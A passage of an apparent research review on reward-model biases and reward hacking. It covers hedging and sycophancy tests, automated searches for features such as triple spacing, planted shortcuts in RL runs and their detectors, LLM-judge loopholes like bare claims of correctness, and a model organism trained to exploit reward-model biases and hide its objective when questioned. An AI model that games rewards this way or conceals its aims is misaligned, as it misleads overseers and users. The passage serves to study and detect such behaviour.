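| Reward model | Concise correct answer beats a wrong one | Verbose correct answer beats a wrong one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges | Agreement with the user's wrong answer |
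|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |

To test for a length preference, Fein and colleagues took correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging about 170 to 185 words, and had a language model expand the correct ones to an average of 477 words. An older reward model could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it picked the correct solution 84% of the time after the expansion. Four newer models did worse with the expanded solutions. Their developers had trained them on data selected to remove the length preference, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this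 overcorrected.

However, the edit changed more than length, because the instruction asked for more explanation, thorough detail on each step and additional context. The newer reward models may penalise surplus explanation of simple arithmetic or errors that the rewriter introduced. Shortening the expanded answers again, as RATE would, could show how much of the drop in reward comes from rewriting. The result also should not be generalised to all topics, since Lamparth and colleagues found that leading reward models favoured longer answers on AlpacaEval's open-ended prompts before any correction.

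The test for hedging gave each answer one of two fixed openings, "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Hedging a correct answer cut the rate at which it beat a wrong one by 22.6 points, averaged over the five reward models. On multiple-choice mathematics questions that they had got wrong, the four newer models still preferred the direct version of the correct answer at least 99% of the time. Fein and colleagues argue that a wrong answer should be penalized less when it is hedged, so these preferences reward unjustified confidence. A related test added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer. The label that a reward model scored highest was only weakly correlated with whether the model could identify the correct answer (at most 0.35).

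The inserted words more than double the length of a very short answer, and chatbots seldom answer in one sentence, so the size of the penalty may not carry over to full responses. The direction of the effect also depends on the subject. When both versions gave a wrong answer, the AllenAI model preferred the hedged one in 5.6% of the mathematics pairs but in 62.6% of pairs from PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong answers. An average over both would hide this difference, so reports of a measured effect should always state the mix of prompts used and preferably give a separate figure for each topic.

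Agreement with the user is harder to edit, because a response can't be changed to agree with a false claim without also becoming wrong. Fein and colleagues therefore edited the prompt, adding an answer suggested by the user, and checked which possible response scored highest. They kept only questions on which the reward model had scored the correct answer highest without a suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the models scored the user's answer highest in 24% to 63% of cases.

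Part of this effect may come from the added sentence disturbing the rankings. A correct suggestion should have left every ranking unchanged, but the older DeBERTa model's rankings matched it only 60% of the time, slightly less often than they matched a wrong one. For that model, the suggestion seems to have disrupted the rankings more than it shifted them toward agreement. The AllenAI model's rankings matched correct suggestions 99.6% of the time and wrong ones 58.3% of the time, which is much clearer evidence that it rewards agreement.

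## Automated search for the features a reward model overvalues

A controlled edit can only test a feature that someone already suspects, and nobody had suspected that reward models favour extra spaces between words. To find unexpected preferences like this one, several research groups now have language models read scored responses and propose features to test.

### From scored responses to named features

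Most studies still start from a hand-written list of features, such as Zhang and colleagues' seven formatting patterns or the 15 attributes that Jiang and colleagues varied when rewriting responses. A fixed list makes results easy to compare between reward models.

To find features that are not on the list, a researcher can show a language model several responses to one prompt, with their scores, and ask what the high-scoring ones have in common. The responses should share a prompt, because otherwise the language model may describe which topics score well. Given eight answers about pruning roses, for example, it may report that the top three name a month, address the reader as "you" and end with an offer of help. With only eight texts, some of these patterns will be coincidences. Repeating this over a few hundred prompts produces a long set of proposals, many of which are different wordings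 of one feature, such as "ends with an offer of help" and "invites follow-up questions".

Clustering merges these near-duplicates. Testing the same feature five times wastes edits, makes the final list seem to contain more distinct features than it does, and makes the correction for multiple tests stricter. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) found that a language model grouped about 256 proposals more accurately than a method that compared their embeddings, which represent each description as a list of numbers.

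### Two scores for every candidate

Wang and colleagues audited the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Llama 3.1, which ranked highest on the leaderboard among the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested. They searched one topic at a time because a preference may hold only for some kinds of prompt. When they checked seven known formatting features, the reward model favoured only bold text across a broad mix of 512 prompts, but it also strongly favoured lists on 64 requests for how-to guides. They wrote 20 topics by hand, such as Python debugging and requests for the assistant's political opinions, and had language models generate the prompts for each.

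Six open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters wrote the responses. The proposer, a language model, received several responses to the same prompt, sorted by score. Its instructions did not mention reward models or biases, since that might have led it to repeat biases described in its training data. To direct the proposer towards features that look like faults, Wang and colleagues also reversed the scores, so that the response with the highest reward appeared to have the lowest, and asked which features were more common among the low-scoring responses.

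GPT-5 mini then edits sampled responses to add each candidate feature. The reward gain is the average change in the reward model's score, and the win rate is how often a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with the feature, counting a tie as half a win. Wang and colleagues call the feature a bias if the reward gain is above zero and the win rate is below 50%. Because few of the sampled responses already had the feature, they used the original response as the version without it. This halves the number of rewrites, but the comparison still includes side effects of rewriting that a second rewrite would cancel.

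The search starts with 64 candidate features per topic. Each round first drops candidates that lower the reward, up to 40% of the list, and then those the judge prefers, up to 30%. It keeps the candidates with the best trade-off between a high reward gain and a low win rate with the judge. Suppose one feature has a gain of 1.5 and a win rate of 40%, another has 0.5 and 10%, and a third has 0.4 and 30%. The search drops the third first because it has a lower gain and a higher win rate than the second. The other two stay because neither is better on both measures. A language model then writes four variations of each remaining candidate. After five rounds, ten candidates remain for each topic.

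These ten had done well on small batches of prompts, partly by luck, so Wang and colleagues tested them again on held-out prompts. This time GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast each wrote the edits, so that the results would depend less on any one rewriter. The researchers applied a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of candidates tested. With ten candidates, the raw p-values for both the reward gain and the win rate had to be below 0.005 to pass at the 5% level. Finally, they removed duplicates and features that people would not mind, which left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics.

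### The ten confirmed features

The last test of the 17 candidates used new prompts and a threshold of 1%. Each candidate had three p-values for the reward gain, one per rewriter. Wang and colleagues doubled the middle one and multiplied it by 17, and did the same for the win rate. For example, p-values of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.6 give 2 × 0.0002 × 17 = 0.0068, so a candidate can pass even if one rewriter shows no effect. Ten of the 17 passed for both the reward model and the judge. The table gives their results in the order GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast.

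| Topic | Feature | Reward gain | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | Uncited quotation from a named official or agency | 1.29, 1.24, 1.10 | 18%, 14%, 8% |
| The model's consciousness | Bracketed explanations of technical terms | 2.16, 1.47, 1.54 | 36%, 39%, 26% |
| The model's consciousness | Claim to keep learning from interactions | 0.84, 0.95, 0.57 | 12%, 11%, 12% |
| Political opinions | Opening that claims objectivity as an AI | 1.16, 1.33, 1.32 | 36%, 41%, 40% |
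| Political opinions | Three spaces between words | 1.27, 1.20, 1.00 | 2%, 2%, 2% |
| Conspiracy theories | Praise for vigilance as responsible scepticism | 0.24, 1.05, 0.39 | 22%, 36%, 9% |
| Conspiracy theories | Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | 2.80, 3.20, 2.46 | 21%, 26%, 17% |
| Conspiracy theories | Encouragement to gather evidence | 1.73, 2.08, −0.17 | 32%, 55%, 11% |
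| Unethical behaviour | Checklist for reporting the behaviour | 2.07, 1.77, 0.58 | 12%, 33%, 16% |
| Unethical behaviour | Common mistakes that lead to discovery | 1.87, 1.57, 0.12 | 23%, 57%, 21% |

Support is weaker for two of the ten features, the encouragement to gather evidence and the common mistakes. For both, the reward rose with the edits by GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku, while the judge objected to the edits by GPT-5 mini and Grok, so only GPT-5 mini's edits produced both results. The two features pass because the rule tests the reward and the judge separately. Requiring both results from the same two rewriters would be stricter.

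The search used only GPT-5 mini to write edits, and this seems to have influenced which candidates survived. In the last test, GPT-5 mini's edits produced the largest reward gain for 12 of the 17 candidates, where chance would give about six. The most extreme case was long, multi-sentence bullet points in ideas for TikTok videos, which raised the reward by 6.37 points with GPT-5 mini and by 0.27 and 0.99 with the other two models. This candidate failed the test.

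Some of the rejected features are worth keeping too. Ending a Python answer with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by about 0.9 points with all three rewriters, while the judge's win rate was exactly 50% each time. Wang and colleagues reject this feature because the judge does not dislike it. Their definition suits a search for harmful features but misses merely useless ones. A gap of 0.9 predicts that raters would choose the version with the phrase 71% of the time, but the judge showed no preference, so the phrase is a shortcut relative to this judge. A policy trained on this reward could well learn to add it.

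### From one typo to triple spaces

The preference for three spaces between words surprised Wang and colleagues most. None of the sampled responses to the political prompts had triple spaces, so the proposer could not have seen the feature in them. But one response contained a typo, and the search got from the typo to triple spaces.

| Step | Feature | Reward gain | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
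| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | 0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 3% |

The reward model penalized the first two features, so neither was a bias. They presumably survived because the search discards only a limited share of the candidates with negative gains and because their win rates were close to the lowest possible, which put them near the best trade-off. A stricter filter would have ended this line of candidates at the first step. The change from doubled words to extra spacing was a lucky variation. The gains in this table come from small batches. In the final test, triple spacing gained 1.0 to 1.3 points.

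The preference also depends on the topic. In 240 comparisons for each of the 20 topics, triple spacing raised the score by 2.37 points for conspiracy theories, 2.31 for questions about the model's consciousness and 1.09 for medical advice. It lowered the score by 2.20 for Python debugging, 2.34 for short scientific explanations and 3.68 for workplace emails. Wang and colleagues describe the preference as common, though not universal, in conversational prompts that call for plain text. The average effect across all 20 topics is only 0.07 points, so a search over one broad mix of prompts would probably have missed the preference.

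According to Fein and colleagues, Skywork trained other reward models in the same way from Qwen3 base models. Repeating the spacing test on those models could show whether the spacing preference came from Llama or from Skywork's preference data.

### Invented details and the width of a description

Another difficulty is that the search can find one case of a broader feature, and the uncited quotation in the table may be an example. The prompts ask about plausible events that never happened, such as a secret change to a video game. The original answer usually declines to confirm the event, while the edited answer attributes a made-up statement to the company. Wang and colleagues suspected that the reward model favoured invented material in general. Before seeing the test results, they wrote a broader description by hand, covering specific invented details and subtly false information about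 the event. The rewriters had to add this material without turning a refusal into an answer or an answer into a refusal.

The broader feature raised the reward by 2.52 points (± 0.51), about twice as much as the quotation. A gap of 2.52 implies that raters would choose the version with invented details in 93% of pairs, but the judge preferred it in only 15.6%. Wang and colleagues speculate that such preferences partly explain why language models become more convincing, without becoming more accurate, when developers train them on human feedback.

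A developer who read only the automated list might have added training data against fake quotations and left the wider preference in place. The search has no step that looks for the most general description that still works, and it tends to move towards narrower ones, as it did from typos to triple spaces. Someone has to read the edited pairs, write broader and narrower versions of the descriptions, and measure each on fresh prompts.

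The same doubt applies to other rows of the table. Among the randomly chosen examples that Wang and colleagues print, all three original responses for the "common mistakes" feature are one- or two-sentence refusals. Adding almost any text to such a short answer might raise its score. If it does, the apparent preferences for mental health advice, a reporting checklist and common mistakes may all reflect a single preference for longer refusals. Appending a neutral sentence to the same refusals would test this.

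### Search in rounds against a single batch

Wang and colleagues compared three settings to find out whether the repeated rounds help. Each setting tested 320 descriptions per topic. The first used five rounds with four variations per survivor, and the second used three rounds with eight. The third tested 64 proposals and four variations of each in one batch, all written without feedback from scores. The researchers scored each setting by summing the reward gains of the surviving features, with a deduction for features that resembled stronger ones already counted.

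The search did best with five rounds, next best with three, and worst with a single batch. The comparison covers the six topics in which any feature survived, and each setting ran only once because of the expense. Wang and colleagues say that firm conclusions would need more independent runs. Finding triple spacing also depended on one typo in one response, so two runs of the same setting might well produce different lists.

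The main expense was calling Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. With one edited response per prompt, the five-round settings would produce up to about 11,000 edits per topic before validation, and the judge has to compare most of them with the originals. Because of this cost, the study covers only one family of reward models.

### Learning to explain single preferences

Wang and colleagues run a new search for every topic. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead train a language model to propose candidate features. This explainer reads a prompt and two responses that the target reward model has scored, and writes short descriptions of what earned the higher score.

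The explainer first learns from about 4,800 examples that GPT-4o wrote. It then proposes several explanations for each new pair of responses, and another model tests each explanation with two edits. One edit adds the proposed feature to the lower-scoring response, and the other removes it from the higher-scoring response. An explanation passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. The explainer then trains on these results to prefer explanations that passed over those that failed.

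This training raised the pass rate. For FsfairX, one of the three target reward models, a trained 4-billion-parameter explainer passed the two-way test 48.4% of the time, compared with 35.6% for GPT-4o without such training. Across all targets and explainer sizes, the trained explainers passed between 38% and 48% of the time. If each edit moved the score up or down at random, 25% of explanations would pass. The attributes that Jiang and colleagues had fixed in advance did no better than that, passing 19% to 23% of the time. More than half of the trained explainers' explanations still fail, so each one should be tested before it is used.

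Passing the test doesn't guarantee that the description is right either. In one example, the question is why cattle can fly, and the lower-scoring answer muddles the point by suggesting that they have wings. The proposed feature is answering directly before giving context. Adding a plain statement at the front that cattle can't fly raises the score from 0.3 to 3.0, but the statement also corrects the answer. The opposite edit moves the same statement from the start of a good answer to its end, and the score falls from 7.1 to 5.8. Sentence order is therefore probably worth closer to 1.3 points than 2.7. The test checks only the direction of each change, so it counts both edits equally.

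He and colleagues combined explanations for 100 pairs into a list of 15 general preferences of RM-Mistral-7B, an older reward model. They grouped the explanations by embedding, had a language model summarize each group, and had a stronger model merge the results. Some of the preferences look like real quality, such as breaking a procedure into ordered steps, and others look superficial, such as a friendly, validating tone. Some preferences also conflict, such as the ones for plain answers with little digression and for background beyond the question. The list doesn't give each preference's size or the type of prompt it applies to, so a reader can't tell which of two conflicting preferences will affect the score more.

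To find the preferences that might be shortcuts, they sampled 50 pairs and kept an explanation only if it passed the two-way test and if human raters had preferred the other response. After merging, six remained:

- Padding that repeats the same content at greater length.
- Formal or technical wording that makes an answer seem more expert.
- Restating the user's own details to appear thorough.
- Adding related topics that the user did not ask about.
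- More decisive wording, as when "you can expect" becomes "you should expect".
- Precise figures for uncertainty, such as a confidence of 80–90%, that make an answer look well calibrated.

The evidence behind these six is thin. If the reward model disagrees with raters about as often as other reward models do, the human filter leaves 10 to 18 of the 50 pairs. The filter also applies to whole responses rather than individual features. Raters may have rejected a response because its answer was wrong, while the reward model scored it higher for its ordered steps. The steps would then pass both conditions even if raters liked them too. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by having their judge compare versions that differ only in the feature.

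He and colleagues then retrained each target using its list. GPT-4o wrote a suspect feature into the rejected response of existing preference pairs, and a second check kept only the pairs in which the preferred response was still better. They mixed the resulting 528 to 811 pairs with the same number of ordinary ones. For comparison, they retrained each model on an equal total of ordinary pairs. The table shows accuracies on benchmarks that test whether a reward model resists superficial features.

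| Reward model | Benchmark | Original | Ordinary pairs | Targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.6% |

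On RewardHackBench, the ordinary pairs alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement. On JudgeBiasBench, the targeted pairs mattered more for the two older reward models, while the newer Skywork model hardly changed. Accuracy on JudgeBench, a general benchmark with known answers, changed by less than two points. A control with randomly chosen features written into the rejected responses would show whether it mattered which features the explainer found. Without it, the gains could come from any training that teaches a reward model to ignore surface changes.

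### Known answers as the reference

A search needs neither a reference judge nor human raters if the questions have correct answers. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou et al., 2026) uses this approach to find biases in LLM judges rather than reward models. It starts with a library of seven known biases, and a 72-billion-parameter teacher model writes one of them into the wrong response of each pair. The judge picks a winner and explains its choice. When it picks the wrong response, it is asked to explain its reasoning again in more depth, and the teacher identifies the bias from this explanation. After merging duplicates, the teacher writes each new bias into the wrong answers of JudgeBench. If the judge's error rate rises, the bias is added to the library for the next round. The search runs for up to four rounds.

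The search found 14 to 48 biases in each of seven small judges, including a preference for novelty and one for answers that exactly match the source text. On average, the biases raised the error rate by 6.9 points. The counts are not a reliable measure of how biased a judge is, because they depend on the teacher. For the same Llama judge, the search found 29 biases with one teacher, and 19 and 9 with two others. The search also counts any feature that raises the error rate, with no significance test, so a feature with no effect would be counted about half the time.

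Length may also explain much of the effect. The edited wrong answers were about a third longer, and on a second benchmark they raised the Llama judge's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%. When Lai and colleagues cut them back to their original length, the error rate fell to 27.9%. They stress that it stayed above the starting value, which didn't happen when they cut back answers they had only lengthened. But the cut removed 18.5 of the 21.5 added points. It may also have removed the biased text, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the effect came from length.

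### A reference judge with the same bias

BiasScope also bears on a weakness in Wang and colleagues' search. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 favors the same empty feature as the reward model, the feature's win rate rises above 50% and the search discards it, treating it as a real improvement. Lai and colleagues took ten biases they had found in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge and wrote them into the wrong answers of JudgeBench. They kept the 1,178 pairs that a larger Qwen model judged wrongly whichever answer came first and that passed a human check. They then tested five strong judges on these pairs. Four did no better than random guessing, including GPT-4o, which chose the wrong answer 74.7% of the time. Doubao-Seed-1.6 chose the wrong answer in 20.4% of pairs.

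These error rates are higher than they would be on ordinary pairs, because the pairs were selected for having already misled one model. Even so, features found in a tiny judge also misled judges from different developers, so a reference judge may well share some of a reward model's errors. A judge from a different model family should share fewer of them, as with the second reward model in Adv-RM.

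Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little, and they print edited responses so that readers can see that the listed features are undesirable. These examples don't reveal the features that the judge liked and the search discarded. Finding those would take human raters or questions with known answers, but such questions cover facts, mathematics and code, and leave out most of the conversational prompts where the ten confirmed features appeared.

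### Synthetic prompts

Wang and colleagues searched topic by topic, using prompts written entirely by language models. The researchers chose the topics partly because they might elicit interesting responses. They had first tried public chat logs but found it hard to get coherent, non-toxic groups of prompts that covered a wide range of topics. Because the prompts didn't come from real users, the resulting list shows that the preferences exist but not how often they would matter in use. For example, triple spacing earns a bonus on conspiracy theories and a much larger penalty on workplace emails, so its net effect on a chatbot's average reward depends on how many of its users are writing emails. Developers have that information for their own products and could run the same search on prompts sampled from real traffic.

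## Tests against planted shortcuts and against later training runs

An automated search produces a list of suspected shortcuts, but researchers can't count the ones it missed because nobody has a complete list for a real reward model. To test a method, they plant a shortcut themselves and check whether the method finds it. They can also use samples from a starting policy to predict how training will change its outputs, then run the training and compare the results with the prediction.

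### How often a search proposes a planted feature

Wang and colleagues tested the first step of the search that led them to the preference for triple spaces. In that step, a language model reads scored responses and proposes candidate features. They used three features that a short program can detect: an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headings, and lists. The same reward model supplied the scores for both the audited model and the reference judge. When a response had the feature, they raised its audited score and lowered its reference score by the same amount. They added random noise to both scores to represent everything else that affects them.

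The proposer still suggested the affirmative opening when the noise was much larger than the bonus. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the proposer doesn't only name features that separate high scores from low ones. If so, it might name the opening even without a bonus, and the result may not be a strength. A run with the bonus set to zero would show how often it does.

Recall depended heavily on how common the feature was. It was highest when many responses had the feature and many lacked it, and it fell as the feature became very rare or very common, much as the p(1−p) term in the covariance does. Each point comes from only ten trials, so the curve is rough. For example, eight successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 49% to 94%.

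Wang and colleagues conclude that their search probably missed no obvious and pervasive bias. The test supports this for features as common and as easy to describe as lists. It does not cover rare features or the later rounds of the search, where triple spaces emerged. All three planted features are also well known in the literature, so the proposer may have recognized them more easily than it would a new one.

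### Eight training runs with one planted bias each

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in the reward itself and trained policies on it. Their testbed, CHERRL, uses one LLM judge to grade a response against a rubric and a second one to check for a single feature:

reward = rubric score + 0.5 · b,

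where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. The policy trains on the sum, while the researchers track the two parts separately and can see when one rises without the other.

Wang, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt. In each run they planted one of four features: particular words, phrases wishing the user well, self-praise, or a fixed structure. The prompts came from VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, or from HealthBench. The onset in the table is the step at which both the average bonus and the feature's share among high-scoring responses had passed set thresholds. They tried twelve combinations of thresholds and used the onset step that came up most often.

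| Prompts | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed structure | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | Good wishes | – | none |
| HealthBench | Good wishes | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| HealthBench | Fixed structure | – | none |

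The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful responses. In both sets of prompts, features with higher ratios took off earlier. If the ratios were irrelevant, the two groups of three would both appear in this order about once in 36 times, so the pattern is suggestive but rests on few runs.

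The covariance formula gives a reason to expect it. The covariance of feature b with this reward is b's covariance with the rubric score plus 0.5 · p(1−p), where p is b's base rate. The odds ratio reflects the first term. Both terms can also be close to zero if the feature is very rare, and Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that rarity explains the two runs without exploitation.

### Reading the training outputs for the shortcut

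CHERRL also provides a test for methods that read training outputs. Wang, Hao and colleagues built one such method, RHDA (Reward Hacking Detection Agent). This language-model agent receives the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores from every stage of training, but not the two separate parts of the reward. It compares early and late responses, forms a hypothesis about the shortcut, measures how often the suspected feature occurs at different steps, and narrows down when the feature began to spread rapidly.

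RHDA was compared with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, on the six runs in which exploitation occurred. Only the timing was scored. The last column of the table compares each detector's label for the shortcut with the feature that was planted.

| Detector | Average error in onset (steps) | Label fits the planted feature |
|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 20 | 4 of 6 |
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B | 28 | 3 of 6 |
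| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet | 45 | 6 of 6 |

RHDA dated the shortcut more accurately than it named it. On the HealthBench run with self-praise, the larger version put the onset at step 459, one step from the reference, but named a formatting template as the shortcut. A developer who acted on that label would have corrected the wrong feature. Some of RHDA's labels were wrong even though its evidence was right. In one case, it gave longer responses as the label but cited the planted phrase "feel free" as evidence.

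Simpler monitors did much worse. They judged three responses at each of 16 steps in isolation, and they raised no alarm in three of the six runs. Giving them the scores as well didn't help. RHDA failed when it had too few tool calls to look at the middle of training. In an early trial with another model, it compared little more than the first and last checkpoints and put the onset at step 631 instead of 116. Someone reading checkpoints by hand could easily make the same mistake.

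The test didn't include the two runs without exploitation, so it doesn't measure a false-alarm rate. A detector that always flagged some feature that grew during training would often be wrong on ordinary runs, where length and style drift even without exploitation. Wang, Hao and colleagues also left runs with several biases at once for later work.

### Anthropic's auditing game and its replication

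Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit biases of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so, and in 2025 they had four human teams investigate it. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt such a model on Llama 3.3 70B and released it for others to audit.

They first trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed reward-model biases, such as a liking for film recommendations, unnecessary decimal places and chocolate in recipes. They then sampled several responses per prompt, counted how many of these biases each response catered to, and trained the model to prefer the responses with the highest counts. They held out five biases by removing every example where any of them applied. Finally, they trained the model not to reveal its objective when questioned.

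The habits remained after this last stage, so an auditor could still notice them in the outputs, but the model stopped attributing them to biases in the reward models used to train it. Before this stage, it had cited those biases when asked why it gave a probability as odds. Afterwards it called the odds format a helpful way of expressing probabilities. An automated questioner obtained many such admissions before the last stage and almost none after it, even when the questioner was given the biases in advance.

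Two other techniques take the model out of the assistant's role. In one, the model writes the user's next message, and in the other it continues a third-person text about an assistant that behaves strangely. In the original game, 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively, mentioned reward-model biases, but in the replication both rates fell to near zero. So how much an auditor can learn from a model's own account depends on details of its training.

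Access to the model's internal state gave a better lead. Sheshadri and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many components that each tend to respond to certain kinds of text. One component was active on the synthetic documents and also where the model recommended a film, added a needless decimal place or catered to another of the biases. In the original Llama model, this component responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so its meaning would not be obvious to someone who didn't already know the answer. They ran no auditing game on the replica and don't know whether the component would have helped a team find the hidden objective.

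The held-out biases matter most for inferring a reward from outputs. The model catered to them more after training, although no training pair had rewarded this. An observer who saw film recommendations and some held-out habit rise together would conclude that the reward favoured both, and would be wrong about the second. The documents had linked the habits in this case. It is unclear how often ordinary training creates such links, though OpenAI's account of goblins spreading beyond the Nerdy prompt suggests that a habit can spread beyond the contexts where it was rewarded.

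### Predicting which flaw a policy exploits first

The second kind of test starts before training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studied LLM judges that compare an answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one. Earlier work had shown that such judges sometimes accept a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is correct. Lyu and colleagues collected 14 such patterns and asked which ones a policy would learn to use.

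The prediction is based on exposure, the expected number of rewarded uses of a pattern per training step. Exposure is the rate at which the starting policy writes the pattern, times the rate at which the judge accepts it, times the 256 responses in each step. In one run, the starting policy claimed authority for its answer in 2.13% of responses, and the judge accepted this 61% of the time, for an exposure of 3.3. The policy wrote an empty explanation in 0.59% of responses, and the judge accepted this 90% of the time, for an exposure of 1.4. As predicted, the claim of authority came first.

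The 1.5-billion-parameter policy rarely wrote any of the patterns unprompted, so Lyu and colleagues planted them at controlled rates by fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps with seven judges, and the policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the runs. They then repeated four runs with a rule that blocked one pattern, and added six new runs in which exposure and one of its two factors pointed to different patterns.

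| Runs with exploitation | Number | First pattern had the highest exposure | First pattern had the highest acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| One pattern blocked | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Two patterns planted | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The judge's general accuracy did not predict whether it would be exploited. A verifier that was right on 97.9% of ordinary answers was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while the model its developers had made it from, which was right on 93.3%, was exploited in one.

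For a reward of 1 or 0, a pattern's covariance with the reward is p(a − q), where p is how often the policy writes the pattern, a is how often the judge accepts it, and q is how often the judge accepts the policy's responses in general. Exposure is proportional to p · a and ignores q, which helps explain its one wrong prediction. In that run, the judge accepted the favoured pattern 30% of the time and responses in general 26% of the time, so the pattern had almost no advantage and its frequency stayed flat. A score that includes q also failed to predict the winning pattern there, but across the core runs it separated exploited from unexploited patterns better than exposure did.

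The same term helps explain why exploitation occurred only on hard problems. On those problems the judges accepted 19% to 23% of all responses early in training, so a trick they accepted scored well above the average response. On easy problems they accepted 61% to 67%, and the policy scored as well by answering properly.

Exposure predicts the first exploit but not the next one. Four runs each had two planted patterns, a common one and a rarer one that the judge accepted more often. In three of them, the rarer pattern had taken over by step 300. Once most responses use the first exploit, q approaches that exploit's acceptance rate, so only a pattern the judge accepts more often can still spread.

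### Forecasting the effect of a changed reward model

Developers who repair a reward model want to know how the policy will respond. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, forecast the change in a feature as

change ≈ κ · average over prompts of Cov(f, r_new − r_old),

where f is the feature, the covariance is taken among responses to the same prompt, and κ is a constant that reflects how far training moves the policy. They estimated the covariances from 16 responses to each of 200 prompts, before any further training.

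To test this, they retrained a small reward model to score headings and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources higher or lower. They then trained six policies for 200 more steps against each of eight edited versions and an unedited control, 54 runs in all. With two of the edited versions, many responses grew until they hit the length limit, and a rule fixed in advance excluded those versions from the main analysis. That left 24 changes in feature frequency to forecast. For 20 of them, the predicted direction was the same for all six policies, and all 20 changes went in that direction.

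They compared the covariance forecast with one built from controlled edits. The second forecast combines the drop in score when each feature is deleted with the features' covariances with one another. The table gives the share of the change by steps 160–200 that each forecast explained.

| Forecast based on | Headings and bold | List markers | Length | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance with the change in reward | 71% | 91% | 84% | 82% |
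| Effects from controlled edits | 87% | 66% | 7% | 50% |

The controlled edits worked well for the formatting they were used to test but almost completely missed the change in length, because nobody can shorten a response without changing something else about it. An edited reward model may also give higher scores to the longer responses that contain headings, which only the covariance detects. Controlled edits are therefore still better evidence of what a reward model rewards, but the covariance better predicts what a policy will do.

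Wang, Zhang and colleagues fitted κ to the same runs, so the 82% measures how well the pattern of changes fits after their overall size is adjusted. In a stricter test, they froze κ and replaced the reward model with three better-trained ones. The forecast got all seven stable directions right and explained 66% of the change. The fitted values of κ were between 41 and 49, while the ideal formula for training with a KL penalty gives 1/λ = 200 here. After 200 steps, the policies had moved about a quarter as far as that formula implies.

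Forecasts of quality became inaccurate sooner. Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between the original reward model's score and a gold reward from two stronger reward models, and ranked the six edits by how much they expected each to widen it. At steps 20–30 the forecast ranking agreed closely with the observed one (a rank correlation of 0.94). By steps 160–200 the correlation was −0.77, so the forecast order was nearly backwards. Judging the edits by a 30-step trial run would also have misled a developer. The reversal also appeared with GRPO, but not with the three better-trained reward models, where the order stayed as forecast.

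The reason for the reversal in order is uncertain. The distance the policies moved might explain it, since they moved furthest under edits that lowered the score for headings, which they already used heavily, and the gap widened most where they had moved furthest. But when the researchers tested this explanation directly, the gold reward didn't fall in step with the distance. They also remeasured the covariances after 400 steps of training on a reward model with lower scores for formatting. The pressure to remove formatting had doubled with a strong KL penalty and changed sign with a weaker one.

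### Do weaknesses matter if no policy reaches them?

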